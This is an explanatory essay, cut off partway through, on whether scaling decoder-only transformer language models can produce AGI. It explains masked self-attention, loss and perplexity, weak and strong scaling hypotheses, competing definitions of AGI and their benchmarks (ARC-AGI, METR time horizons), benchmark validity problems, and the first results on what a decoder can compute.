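# Whether scaling decoder-only transformer language models can produce artificial general intelligence

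## The architecture, the training objective and the claim about scaling them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce a paragraph, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats. OpenAI's GPT models and most of their well-known rivals use the decoder-only transformer, a design that descends from an architecture Google researchers published in 2017.

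Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with broad, human-like competence instead of skill at one task, but definitions vary a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, mostly uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

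The two ideas came together because of the results OpenAI got by making its GPT models bigger. GPT-2, released in 2019, could write coherent paragraphs. GPT-3, released in 2020, was over a hundred times larger but otherwise much the same, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, which nobody had trained it to do. This raised the question of whether further scaling, with no new idea, would eventually produce AGI, which Sarma and colleagues call arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. The question is hard to judge without knowing what the model does and what its training rewards.

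### Masked self-attention

The network first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the text. At this stage, the vector for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or loans. Self-attention then adds context by mixing information from other positions into each position's vector.

The network multiplies each position's vector by three matrices learned in training, producing a query, a key and a value. The query represents the sort of information that would be useful at this position, the key represents the sort of information this position has to offer, and the value is the information itself. These descriptions are loose, because nobody assigns the meanings and training only adjusts the matrices to reduce prediction error. To measure how well one position's query fits another's key, the network takes their dot product, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry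 and adding up the results.

Stack the queries as the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys and values as the rows of K and V. The whole operation is then

softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

QKᵀ is the table of all the dot products, with a row for each position that gathers information and a column for each position it might gather from. Dot products tend to grow roughly in proportion to √d, where d is the length of a query or key, and dividing by √d cancels that growth. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total. The mask, M, adds zero to the scores for a position itself and everything before it, and minus infinity to the scores for everything after it. Since e to the minus infinity is zero, later positions get no weight.

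As an example, suppose the text is "the cat sat", each word is a token, and d is 4, so √d is 2. In a real model, each token's value is a long vector, but this example uses a single number.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| cat | (2, 0, 2, −2) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 10 |
| sat | (0, 0, 2, 2) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 |

The query for "sat" has a dot product of 0 with the key of "the", 4 with the key of "cat" (2×1 + 2×1) and 2 with its own key. Halving these gives scores of 0, 2 and 1. The mask changes nothing, because no position here comes after "sat". Softmax gives weights of 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, and the output is 0.090×2 + 0.665×10 + 0.245×4, or about 7.81. About two thirds of the weight goes to "cat", which is desirable because "cat" is the subject of "sat".

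In the row for "cat", the dot products are 2, 0 and 4. Halving them gives 1, 0 and 2, and the mask replaces the 2 with minus infinity. The resulting weights are 0.731 on "the", 0.269 on "cat" and exactly 0 on "sat", for an output of about 4.15. Without the mask, "sat" would get 0.665 of the weight. That would ruin the training, because the network has to predict the next token at the position of "cat", and it could copy "sat" instead.

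No token comes before "the", and the weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, so "the" puts a weight of 1 on itself. Some recent models relax this requirement. OpenAI reports that its open-weight model gpt-oss adds a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, which lets a position attend to no token at all.

The mask also makes training efficient. In one pass over a text of a thousand tokens, the network makes about a thousand predictions, each without access to the token it is predicting.

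A real layer runs many of these operations, called heads, side by side. Each head has its own three matrices, and the layer combines their results. Apart from the mask, nothing in the formula depends on word order, so designers feed in each token's position separately.

### The feed-forward layer and the stack

Attention moves information between positions, and the feed-forward layer after it processes each position separately. This layer multiplies the position's vector x by a matrix W₁ to get a longer vector, often about four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function f to each entry (an early choice was to replace negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix W₂ to return to the original length. The result is W₂ f(W₁x). Without f, multiplying by the two matrices would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix.

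Both layers add their output to the vector already there, so the vector at each position is a running total. One attention layer and one feed-forward layer make a block, and large models have dozens of blocks (GPT-3 has 96). In the upper blocks, the vector at "bank" can reflect everything earlier in the text that is relevant to it.

After the last block, the network multiplies each position's vector by a matrix that has a row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so the model outputs that many probabilities each time it predicts.

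### Loss and perplexity

Training needs a measure of how good those probabilities are. The standard one is the average negative log probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum over all N predicted tokens of log p(token | the tokens before it)

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the training loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", "like" a probability of 0.25 after "I really", and "chocolate" a probability of 0.02 after "I really like". The negative natural logs of these probabilities are 2.30, 1.39 and 3.91, and the loss is their average, 2.53. Just over half of the loss comes from "chocolate", the token with the lowest probability.

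Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 12.6. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 12.6 equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy".

The loss also measures how well the model could compress text. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p, so a program compressing text with this model would need about 11 bits for the three predicted tokens. For this reason, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats "compressor" and "predictor" as equivalent descriptions of a language model.

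Loss figures are comparable only when they come from the same test text. Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of 2.7, but he measured it on OpenAI's internal code, and code is more predictable than conversation. Companies also split text into tokens differently, which changes the loss.

Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the loss on a batch of text, works out which direction of change in each parameter (each entry in the matrices) would lower that loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction. The correct answers come from the text itself, so no one has to label it. The loss measures only how well the model predicts text, so if truthfulness, reasoning or usefulness appear, they appear because they help with prediction.

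### Pretraining, what comes after it, and what grows

Pretraining applies this process to a very large body of text. OpenAI pretrained gpt-oss on a text-only dataset of trillions of tokens, weighted towards science, mathematics, code and general knowledge. The result is a base model, which continues a document plausibly but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their result (a correct proof, a program that passes its tests) rather than for matching a text. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 this way, with pretraining that it describes as "a simple scaling approach" followed by reinforcement learning over many thousands of steps. Developers also build a harness, a program that runs the model in a loop and connects it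 to tools. In Raschka's summary, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply that knowledge.

Whether that gives later training enough credit is in dispute. Pachocki roughly agrees with Raschka, holding that pretraining creates the capabilities and later methods elicit what is already latent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a measure of pretraining misses "at least half the picture". He pointed out that on OpenAI's chart GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so nearly all of the company's progress over that time must have come from later training. Pachocki concedes part of this, noting that letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers does not improve its perplexity but drastically increases its capability.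 The remaining disagreement is partly about whether a skill that needs two stages of training belongs to the first or the second, and the verdict on scaling can depend on the answer.

Scaling increases the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the computation used in training, which grows with the other two. Parameters and data have to grow together because, past some point, increasing only one does little. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and its training took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Until recently, each main GPT release was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer. GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025. Staying on trend would have required about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5.

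### Where the claim comes from

The claim is that a decoder-only transformer trained to predict the next token would be an AGI at some size that is reachable in practice. The size has to be reachable because the debate is about models that could be built.

The most cited precursor of the scaling claim is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning that never mentions transformers. It argues from the history of AI that general methods which exploit growing computation beat methods that build in human expertise. Chess programs based on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later, and Sutton describes similar patterns in speech recognition and computer vision. In each case, building in human knowledge helped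 at first, but progress then plateaued, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning.

The history in Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" supports betting on computation over cleverness, but it doesn't address whether next-token prediction is the right use of that computation. People often take the essay as an endorsement of scaling language models, which is a stretch. Sutton's two scalable methods are search and learning, and pretraining on text uses only learning. He also wanted agents that can make discoveries the way people do, not agents "which contain what we have discovered", and human writing is more or less a store of what people have discovered.

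*The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, made the bet on language models a year later, in response to GPT-3. Gwern had expected the returns to size to be falling off by then, but they were not, and the ability to learn tasks from examples had emerged without being planned. Gwern argues that neural networks memorise fragments and rely on surface cues when a dataset is small or easy, but have to learn general procedures when the problem is large and varied enough. In arithmetic, for example, a network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would need, so at first it memorises them. It cannot store every sum in an internet-sized dataset, and as the data grow, the general procedure becomes the most compact way to predict them. On this view intelligence is "simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences"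 at sufficient scale.

Gwern did not claim that GPT alone would produce AGI, though, and described it as "not the whole picture, but a big part." He expected large pretrained models to be components that other systems would use. The phrase "diverse experiences" also covers more than text. So neither founding document claims that scaling language models alone would produce AGI.

### A weak hypothesis and a strong one

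In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) found that people were using the term "scaling hypothesis" for two different claims.

The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's loss on text it has not seen falls as a power law in the computation spent on training it. The loss equals a·xᵏ, where x is the computation, a and k are constants, and k is negative. Early measurements across vision, language and audio put k between −0.07 and −0.35. Each halving of the loss takes about seven times the computation if k is −0.35, about a thousand times if k is −0.1, and about twenty thousand times if k is −0.07.

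The strong scaling hypothesis is that as the loss falls, models gain cognitive abilities that smaller models lack and that nobody could have predicted by studying those models. People care about this version because a lower loss without new abilities would matter mainly to engineers.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin hold that the weak version is falsifiable, since the curve could flatten, but that the strong version is not, since it never commits to which abilities will appear or when. If a bigger model fails to show some ability, a believer can always say that it needs to be bigger. Pachocki's November 2026 post supports this complaint. He forecast "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but said that he does not know what they will be and that nobody could have predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss. Yet he also reported that OpenAI's models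 began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems once the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. An unfalsifiable hypothesis can still be true, and this one deserves some credit because scaling keeps producing new abilities, even though nobody can predict which will come next.

The strong version can be tested, at least in principle, by checking whether any ability that general intelligence requires stays absent as the loss keeps falling. The size at which each ability appears does not matter for the question about AGI. Someone would first have to list the required abilities, which raises Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's other worry, that nobody has good measures of cognitive ability in machines.

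### Three readings

"Scaling LLMs will get us to AGI" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

On the strict reading, enlarging the base model will eventually produce general intelligence through pretraining alone, with at most some prompting to bring it out. The same-architecture reading allows any kind of training, including reinforcement learning, as long as the network stays a decoder-only transformer. The system reading also allows tools, external memory and a harness that runs the model in a loop, so the whole system, rather than the model alone, has to be generally intelligent.

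If the strict reading is true, so are the other two, because they allow everything it allows and more. Evidence against the strict reading does not refute the other two. If Mowshowitz is right that the progress of 2023 to 2025 came from later training, that counts against the claim that pretraining alone is enough, but not against the claim that a scaled transformer, however trained, can produce AGI.

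The system reading becomes trivial if the harness may contain anything, because the harness could then supply whatever the language model lacks. The claim would be only that AGI is possible and will include a language model. For the claim to be worth arguing about, the model has to do the thinking and the surrounding program has to be fairly simple, with components such as a loop, a file store, a calculator and a web browser.

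Few defenders of scaling now hold the strict view. Sarma and colleagues describe the pro-scaling position as including tool use, document retrieval and step-by-step reasoning, along with "incremental architectural improvements along the way". This position matches the system reading or goes slightly beyond it.

### The argument in five premises

Few people set the case for scaling out as an argument with steps. Here is a reconstruction, starting from the strict reading.

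1. The architecture can carry out the computations that general intelligence needs. In other words, some setting of the parameters, in a network of feasible size, would do the job. This is not obvious, since a transformer does a fixed amount of work for each token it outputs, however hard the question.
2. Training finds such a setting. That a good setting exists does not mean gradient descent will reach it from a finite sample of text. It might stop at a patchwork of memorised cases. Gwern's story about arithmetic is an argument for this premise.
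3. Predicting text well enough demands general abilities. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the best-known case for it: predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to that token. One worry is that the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy, so a model could lower it a good deal without improving on the rare tokens that take real thought.
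4. Scale keeps lowering the loss, and new abilities follow. This joins the weak scaling hypothesis to the strong one.
5. Nothing necessary is left out. A pretrained model's parameters are frozen after training, it has never moved a body through the world, and it has read vastly more than any person. If general intelligence requires learning on the job, or physical experience, or learning from little data, then success on the other four premises would still not be enough.

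Premises 3 and 4 fit together only if the loss keeps falling until the model predicts text "well enough". Some text is inherently unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and Pachocki says that OpenAI does not know where that floor is. The supply of text is also finite. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public human writing between 2026 and 2032.

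The looser readings depend less on some of the premises. If reinforcement learning is allowed, premise 3 matters less, because rewards can require abilities that text prediction does not. Tools and external memory make premise 1 easier to meet, since the model can use a separate program for a long calculation, and they may also help with premise 5. Premise 2 matters just as much on every reading, because training still has to find general solutions rather than brittle ones, whatever signal it uses. That is probably why arguments about generalisation come up whichever reading people have in mind.

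### How opinion divides

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, 76 percent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

The survey had 475 respondents, about 20 percent of them students, according to the society's own report, AAAI (2025). Academia was the main affiliation for 67 percent and corporate research for 19 percent. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent those on robots and embodiment, so the 76 percent may not be a share of all 475. The phrase "current AI approaches" covers more than language models, and it is unclear which of the three readings respondents had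 in mind. The survey also dates from before March 2025, well before the mathematical results that Pachocki describes. It is decent evidence that academic researchers were sceptical at the time, but rather weak evidence about whether they were right.

Dario Amodei, a proponent who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and he expects models that are good at coding and research to help build their successors. Yann LeCun, a sceptic who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, said in early 2025 that nobody will reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (reported in Fortune, 2025). Sutskever, whose argument supports premise 3, now seems to be somewhere in between. He has said that the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers" (quoted in Transformer, *Scaling works. These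 researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*).

LeCun's "just" makes his sentence sound like a rejection of the strict reading only, and many proponents would accept that rejection. But he thinks that models that generate text token by token lack an internal model of the world, any grounding in the senses, and the capacity to plan. If he is right and further training can't fix this, the same-architecture reading fails along with the strict one, and adding a loop and a few tools seems unlikely to make the system reading true.

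## What would count as general intelligence, and how current systems score

Judging whether scaling has produced AGI requires a definition of AGI, and at least six are in use. Some concern how well a system performs and others how efficiently it learns. Most compare the system with people, but they differ on which people. The choice matters a lot because, as of late 2026, the best systems easily meet some definitions and fail others.

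### Performance averaged over every task

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter published the most abstract definition in 2007. They wanted a measure that would apply to any agent at all, so they defined intelligence as average reward over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = the sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent. An environment, μ, is a world with a rule for giving rewards, such as a maze with a reward for reaching the exit. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

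Suppose only three environments existed, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that got half the available reward in every environment would score 0.20. An agent that got full reward in the 5-bit environment and none elsewhere would score 0.03, which seems right for a specialist. But an agent that got full reward in only the 2-bit environment would score 0.25, more than the first agent. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, which depend on the programming language used to write the programs. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that this makes the ranking subjective.

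No language model has a Legg–Hutter score, because nobody can compute K in general or test an agent in infinitely many environments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the measure to argue that intelligence is a continuum, so AGI needs no exact threshold. The report also points out that the theoretical ideal is a learning algorithm. Its proper counterpart is an architecture plus its training method, scored over a lifetime of learning, rather than a trained model.

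### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that performance on a fixed task is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can achieve it with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its amount of practice and how much the new tasks differ from those it has already encountered. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, defines AGI in its September 2026 post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

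The foundation's tests are meant to measure this. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic notions such as objects and counting, so specialist knowledge shouldn't help.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is (human actions / AI actions)², capped at 1. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1 percent for the level, so trying every action scores poorly. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, while the best model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 percent.

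That gap closed in under six months. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 99.95 percent for GPT-6 on 2 September. The table gives scores for three newer models. Its last row comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reported the foundation's results of 4 December.

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | Gemini 4 Argon (October) |
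|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | 93.8% | 91.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, best listed score | 100% | 97.7% | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 70.3% | 81.2% | 49.8% |

The last two rows differ because of the harness. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize publishes both figures and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

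With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more action-efficient than machines, and has acknowledged that they did not. It still does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people learn to do. It is working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

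The score also differs from Chollet's definition. Counting actions measures how much practice a model needs inside a game, but leaves out its earlier practice, which for these models includes trillions of tokens of text and a great deal of further training. People bring decades of experience too, so it isn't obvious how to make the comparison fair.

### Matching a typical person

In 2023 Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating AI systems on two axes, performance and generality. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" system the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To count as general, a system must reach its level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, so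 a chess engine can be superhuman but still narrow. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, notes that Morris and colleagues rated the frontier language models of the time as "emerging AGI" and found no deployed system at the competent level.

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks and equate this with Morris's competent level, though that level compares a system with people skilled at the task. The median person cannot read a chest X-ray, so even a mediocre model does better, but the median radiologist is much harder to match. The best models of 2026 would outperform the median person on most things that an exam can test. Genewein and colleagues still judge that current models are superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough", which puts the models short of AGI even by the easier standard.

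Legg calls the lower boundary "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. "Typically" excludes proving theorems, and "at least" means that exceptional ability in one area doesn't make up for failing at something most people can do. Legg has suggested testing for it in two stages. Researchers first test the system on a broad set of tasks for which they know how people perform, and then a team spends a month or two looking for anything that most people can do and the system can't. Nobody has published the result of such a search on the models of late 2026, though their inability to keep learning after training seems easy to find.

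### A battery of tests designed for people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., October 2025) tries to make the comparison with humans measurable. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its account of versatility is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which psychologists built from decades of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

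The battery covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning on the spot
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got 10 out of 10 for reading and writing and for mathematics, 7 for reasoning, 4 for visual processing and 0 for storing long-term memories.

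These scores predate all the models in the ARC table, which would almost certainly do better on reasoning. The zero for memory is probably harder to improve. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a model with full marks on everything else, and so a score of 90, would still suffer from a kind of amnesia. The equal weights are also a choice, because the psychological model describes how abilities vary among people and doesn't imply that memory storage is worth exactly as much as hearing.

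### Doing valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The RAND study by Sarma and colleagues uses a similar definition. One advantage of defining AGI this way is that people care about economically valuable work, and employers do some of the measuring.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measurement in this area. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

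chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, α sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If α were 1, the model would succeed on a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon, and on 80 percent of tasks a quarter as long. So a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model can reliably complete tasks that take a person 12 hours.

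Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, which it said was near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Newer models may well have outgrown the test. Anthropic estimates that the horizon has lately doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before that. Ability need not be doubling at the same rate. The time people need rises steeply as tasks get harder, so a steady gain in skill can show up as exponential growth in hours.

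Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People still chose the goals, and Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which problems are worth working on. All of this comes from a company with an interest in the answer. It also comes from software, where tests can check results automatically, so it is poor evidence about nursing or sales.

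The phrase "most economically valuable work" is also ambiguous. Much paid work is physical, and OpenAI's definition doesn't specify whether that counts. Automation also changes the value of work. Genewein and colleagues expect cognitive work that AI can do to become a cheap commodity. A task that costs pennies has little economic value, so a system could do a huge share of the work of 2026 but only a small share, by value, of the work that remains.

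### Two hard cases

A system could plausibly prove open theorems but be unable to learn a new job over several months, and another could plausibly do most office work but nothing physical.

AI models came close to being the theorem prover in 2026. OpenAI's models proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes OpenAI's refutation, which came with a machine-checked proof. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis working with Claude. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) collects early reports of it.

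| Definition | Proves theorems, cannot learn a job | Does office work, nothing physical |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No verdict, but loses reward wherever success takes long learning | No verdict, but loses reward wherever success takes motor skill |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Not AGI | Not AGI if "any skill" includes physical ones |
| Morris and colleagues | Doubtful, since learning new skills is part of generality | Can be AGI |
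| Hendrycks and co-authors | Not AGI, at most 90 out of 100 | Can be AGI |
| Most economically valuable work | Probably not AGI | Depends on how much valuable work is physical |
| Minimal AGI | Not AGI | Can be AGI |

The theorem prover does badly by nearly every definition, so solving famous problems is not enough to show general intelligence. Most people can learn a job even though they cannot prove theorems. The definitions are more evenly split on the office system, mainly because they differ on whether "intelligence" should include the use of a body.

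GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, when it scored below 10 percent on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's earlier reasoning. Keeping that reasoning and condensing long histories tripled the score. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had passed the first. So part of what looked like an inability to learn was a loss of earlier reasoning, which a program outside the model fixed. Whether such fixes can work over months in a job, as well as in a short game, is a question about continual learning, meaning lasting learning after training has ended.

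Minimal AGI is probably the most useful bar for the question about scaling. Ordinary people meet it, but a system can't meet it by excelling in one field while lacking another required ability. It also doesn't require physical abilities, which keeps the dispute about physical experience separate.

### The trouble with benchmark totals

Psychologists say a test has "construct validity" if it measures what it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) lists several ways language-model benchmarks fall short. Test questions leak into the training data, companies report their results selectively, and answer keys contain mistakes. Small changes that shouldn't matter, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, can shift scores a lot.

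ARC Prize ran into a version of the leakage problem even with puzzles it had kept private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that frontier models reasoned well mainly where their training had covered the relevant knowledge, and that this allowed new forms of contamination. A model that has trained on enough puzzles in one format can do well on a new puzzle in that format without much ability to learn. The Decoder reports a case from the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness built by hand for one game, scored 97.1 percent on that game and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

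Combining many benchmarks is of limited help in measuring general intelligence. Researchers have applied the statistical methods behind IQ to language models, looking for a common factor that explains why some models do better across many tasks. Kearns found that the dominant factor in such analyses largely reflected model size. This makes it hard to interpret the factor as general intelligence, and using it to argue that scaling produces general intelligence would be circular.

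High scores on one test may not carry over to a closely related one, either. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, at 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. A score also may not show how close a model is to general intelligence. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of the size of GPT-3, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

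Saturation is a simpler problem. Ten models on ARC Prize's list score exactly 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, so the test can no longer tell them apart. Anthropic notes that scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, went from the low single digits to saturation in two years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Saturation shows that models have mastered what a test contains, but not how far beyond it they can go. Test designers respond with harder benchmarks aimed at whatever models still fail, so a low score on a new test is not strong evidence of a general weakness.

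None of the frontier scores in this section comes from a base model. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend), and its rivals also train their models in several stages. The scores therefore do not by themselves support the strict reading, which only scores from base models could test. They are relevant to the same-architecture reading because, according to Anthropic, all current frontier models use the transformer architecture. The ARC-AGI-3 scores with the adapter are relevant to the system reading because a separate program manages part of the model's memory.

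### Whether general intelligence has already arrived

Some people think the search for a threshold is mistaken because general intelligence is already here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in the magazine Noema in October 2023 that frontier models were already general in the ways that count. They said the models could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in many languages and follow instructions for jobs they had not been trained to do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models to ENIAC, the 1940s machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many limitations. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, argued in July 2026 that general intelligence has largely arrived. In April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI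 arrives* reported that the physicist who coined the term "AGI" and the chief executive of Nvidia had both said it was already here.

The argument from breadth has become stronger. AI Forecast Ledger relays a history professor's report that GPT-6.2 Astra used public sources to identify the creator of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes. But breadth is only one of the two axes in Morris's grid, and on that grid Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are describing emerging AGI. If emerging AGI counts as AGI, a transformer had produced it by 2023 and the debate about scaling is over. Most people still arguing about scaling have a higher standard in mind.

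In December 2025 LeCun said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His argument treats the optic nerve as a million fibres, each either on or off, so a yes-or-no visual task is a function of a million bits. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, at 32 bits each, could be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different states, so it could carry out only a vanishingly small fraction of those tasks.

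Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that no finite system can be good at everything, but a brain can in principle learn a vast range of things given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis seems to have the stronger argument, because nearly all the functions in LeCun's count are random patterns with no short description, which nobody would want to compute. Even Legg and Hutter's measure, the most universal of the definitions, gives them almost no weight, because 2^(−K) is practically zero when K, the length of the shortest program, is extremely large. LeCun's point that human abilities are a particular and uneven collection is more convincing. It makes "human-level" a rather arbitrary threshold, but we can still check whether a machine has crossed it.

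## What a masked self-attention decoder can compute

The first premise in the case for scaling is that a decoder of feasible size could carry out the computations that general intelligence requires. Theorists can study this without training a model by working out what the best possible parameters could do. The results depend heavily on whether the model may write intermediate tokens before it answers.

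### A fixed number of steps per token

To produce one token, a decoder passes its vectors through each layer once, in order. Each layer processes all positions and heads in parallel, so it can do a large amount of arithmetic, but an operation that needs one layer's result has to happen in a later layer. GPT-3 has 96 blocks of two layers each, so it can do roughly 192 steps in sequence, regardless of how hard the problem is. A longer input adds positions but no layers. An ordinary computer program, by contrast, can repeat a loop as many times as the input requires.

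Some problems that seem to require sequential steps can be solved in parallel. One example is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The obvious method reads the string from left to right and tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd. A faster method counts all the 1s at once and checks whether the total is odd.
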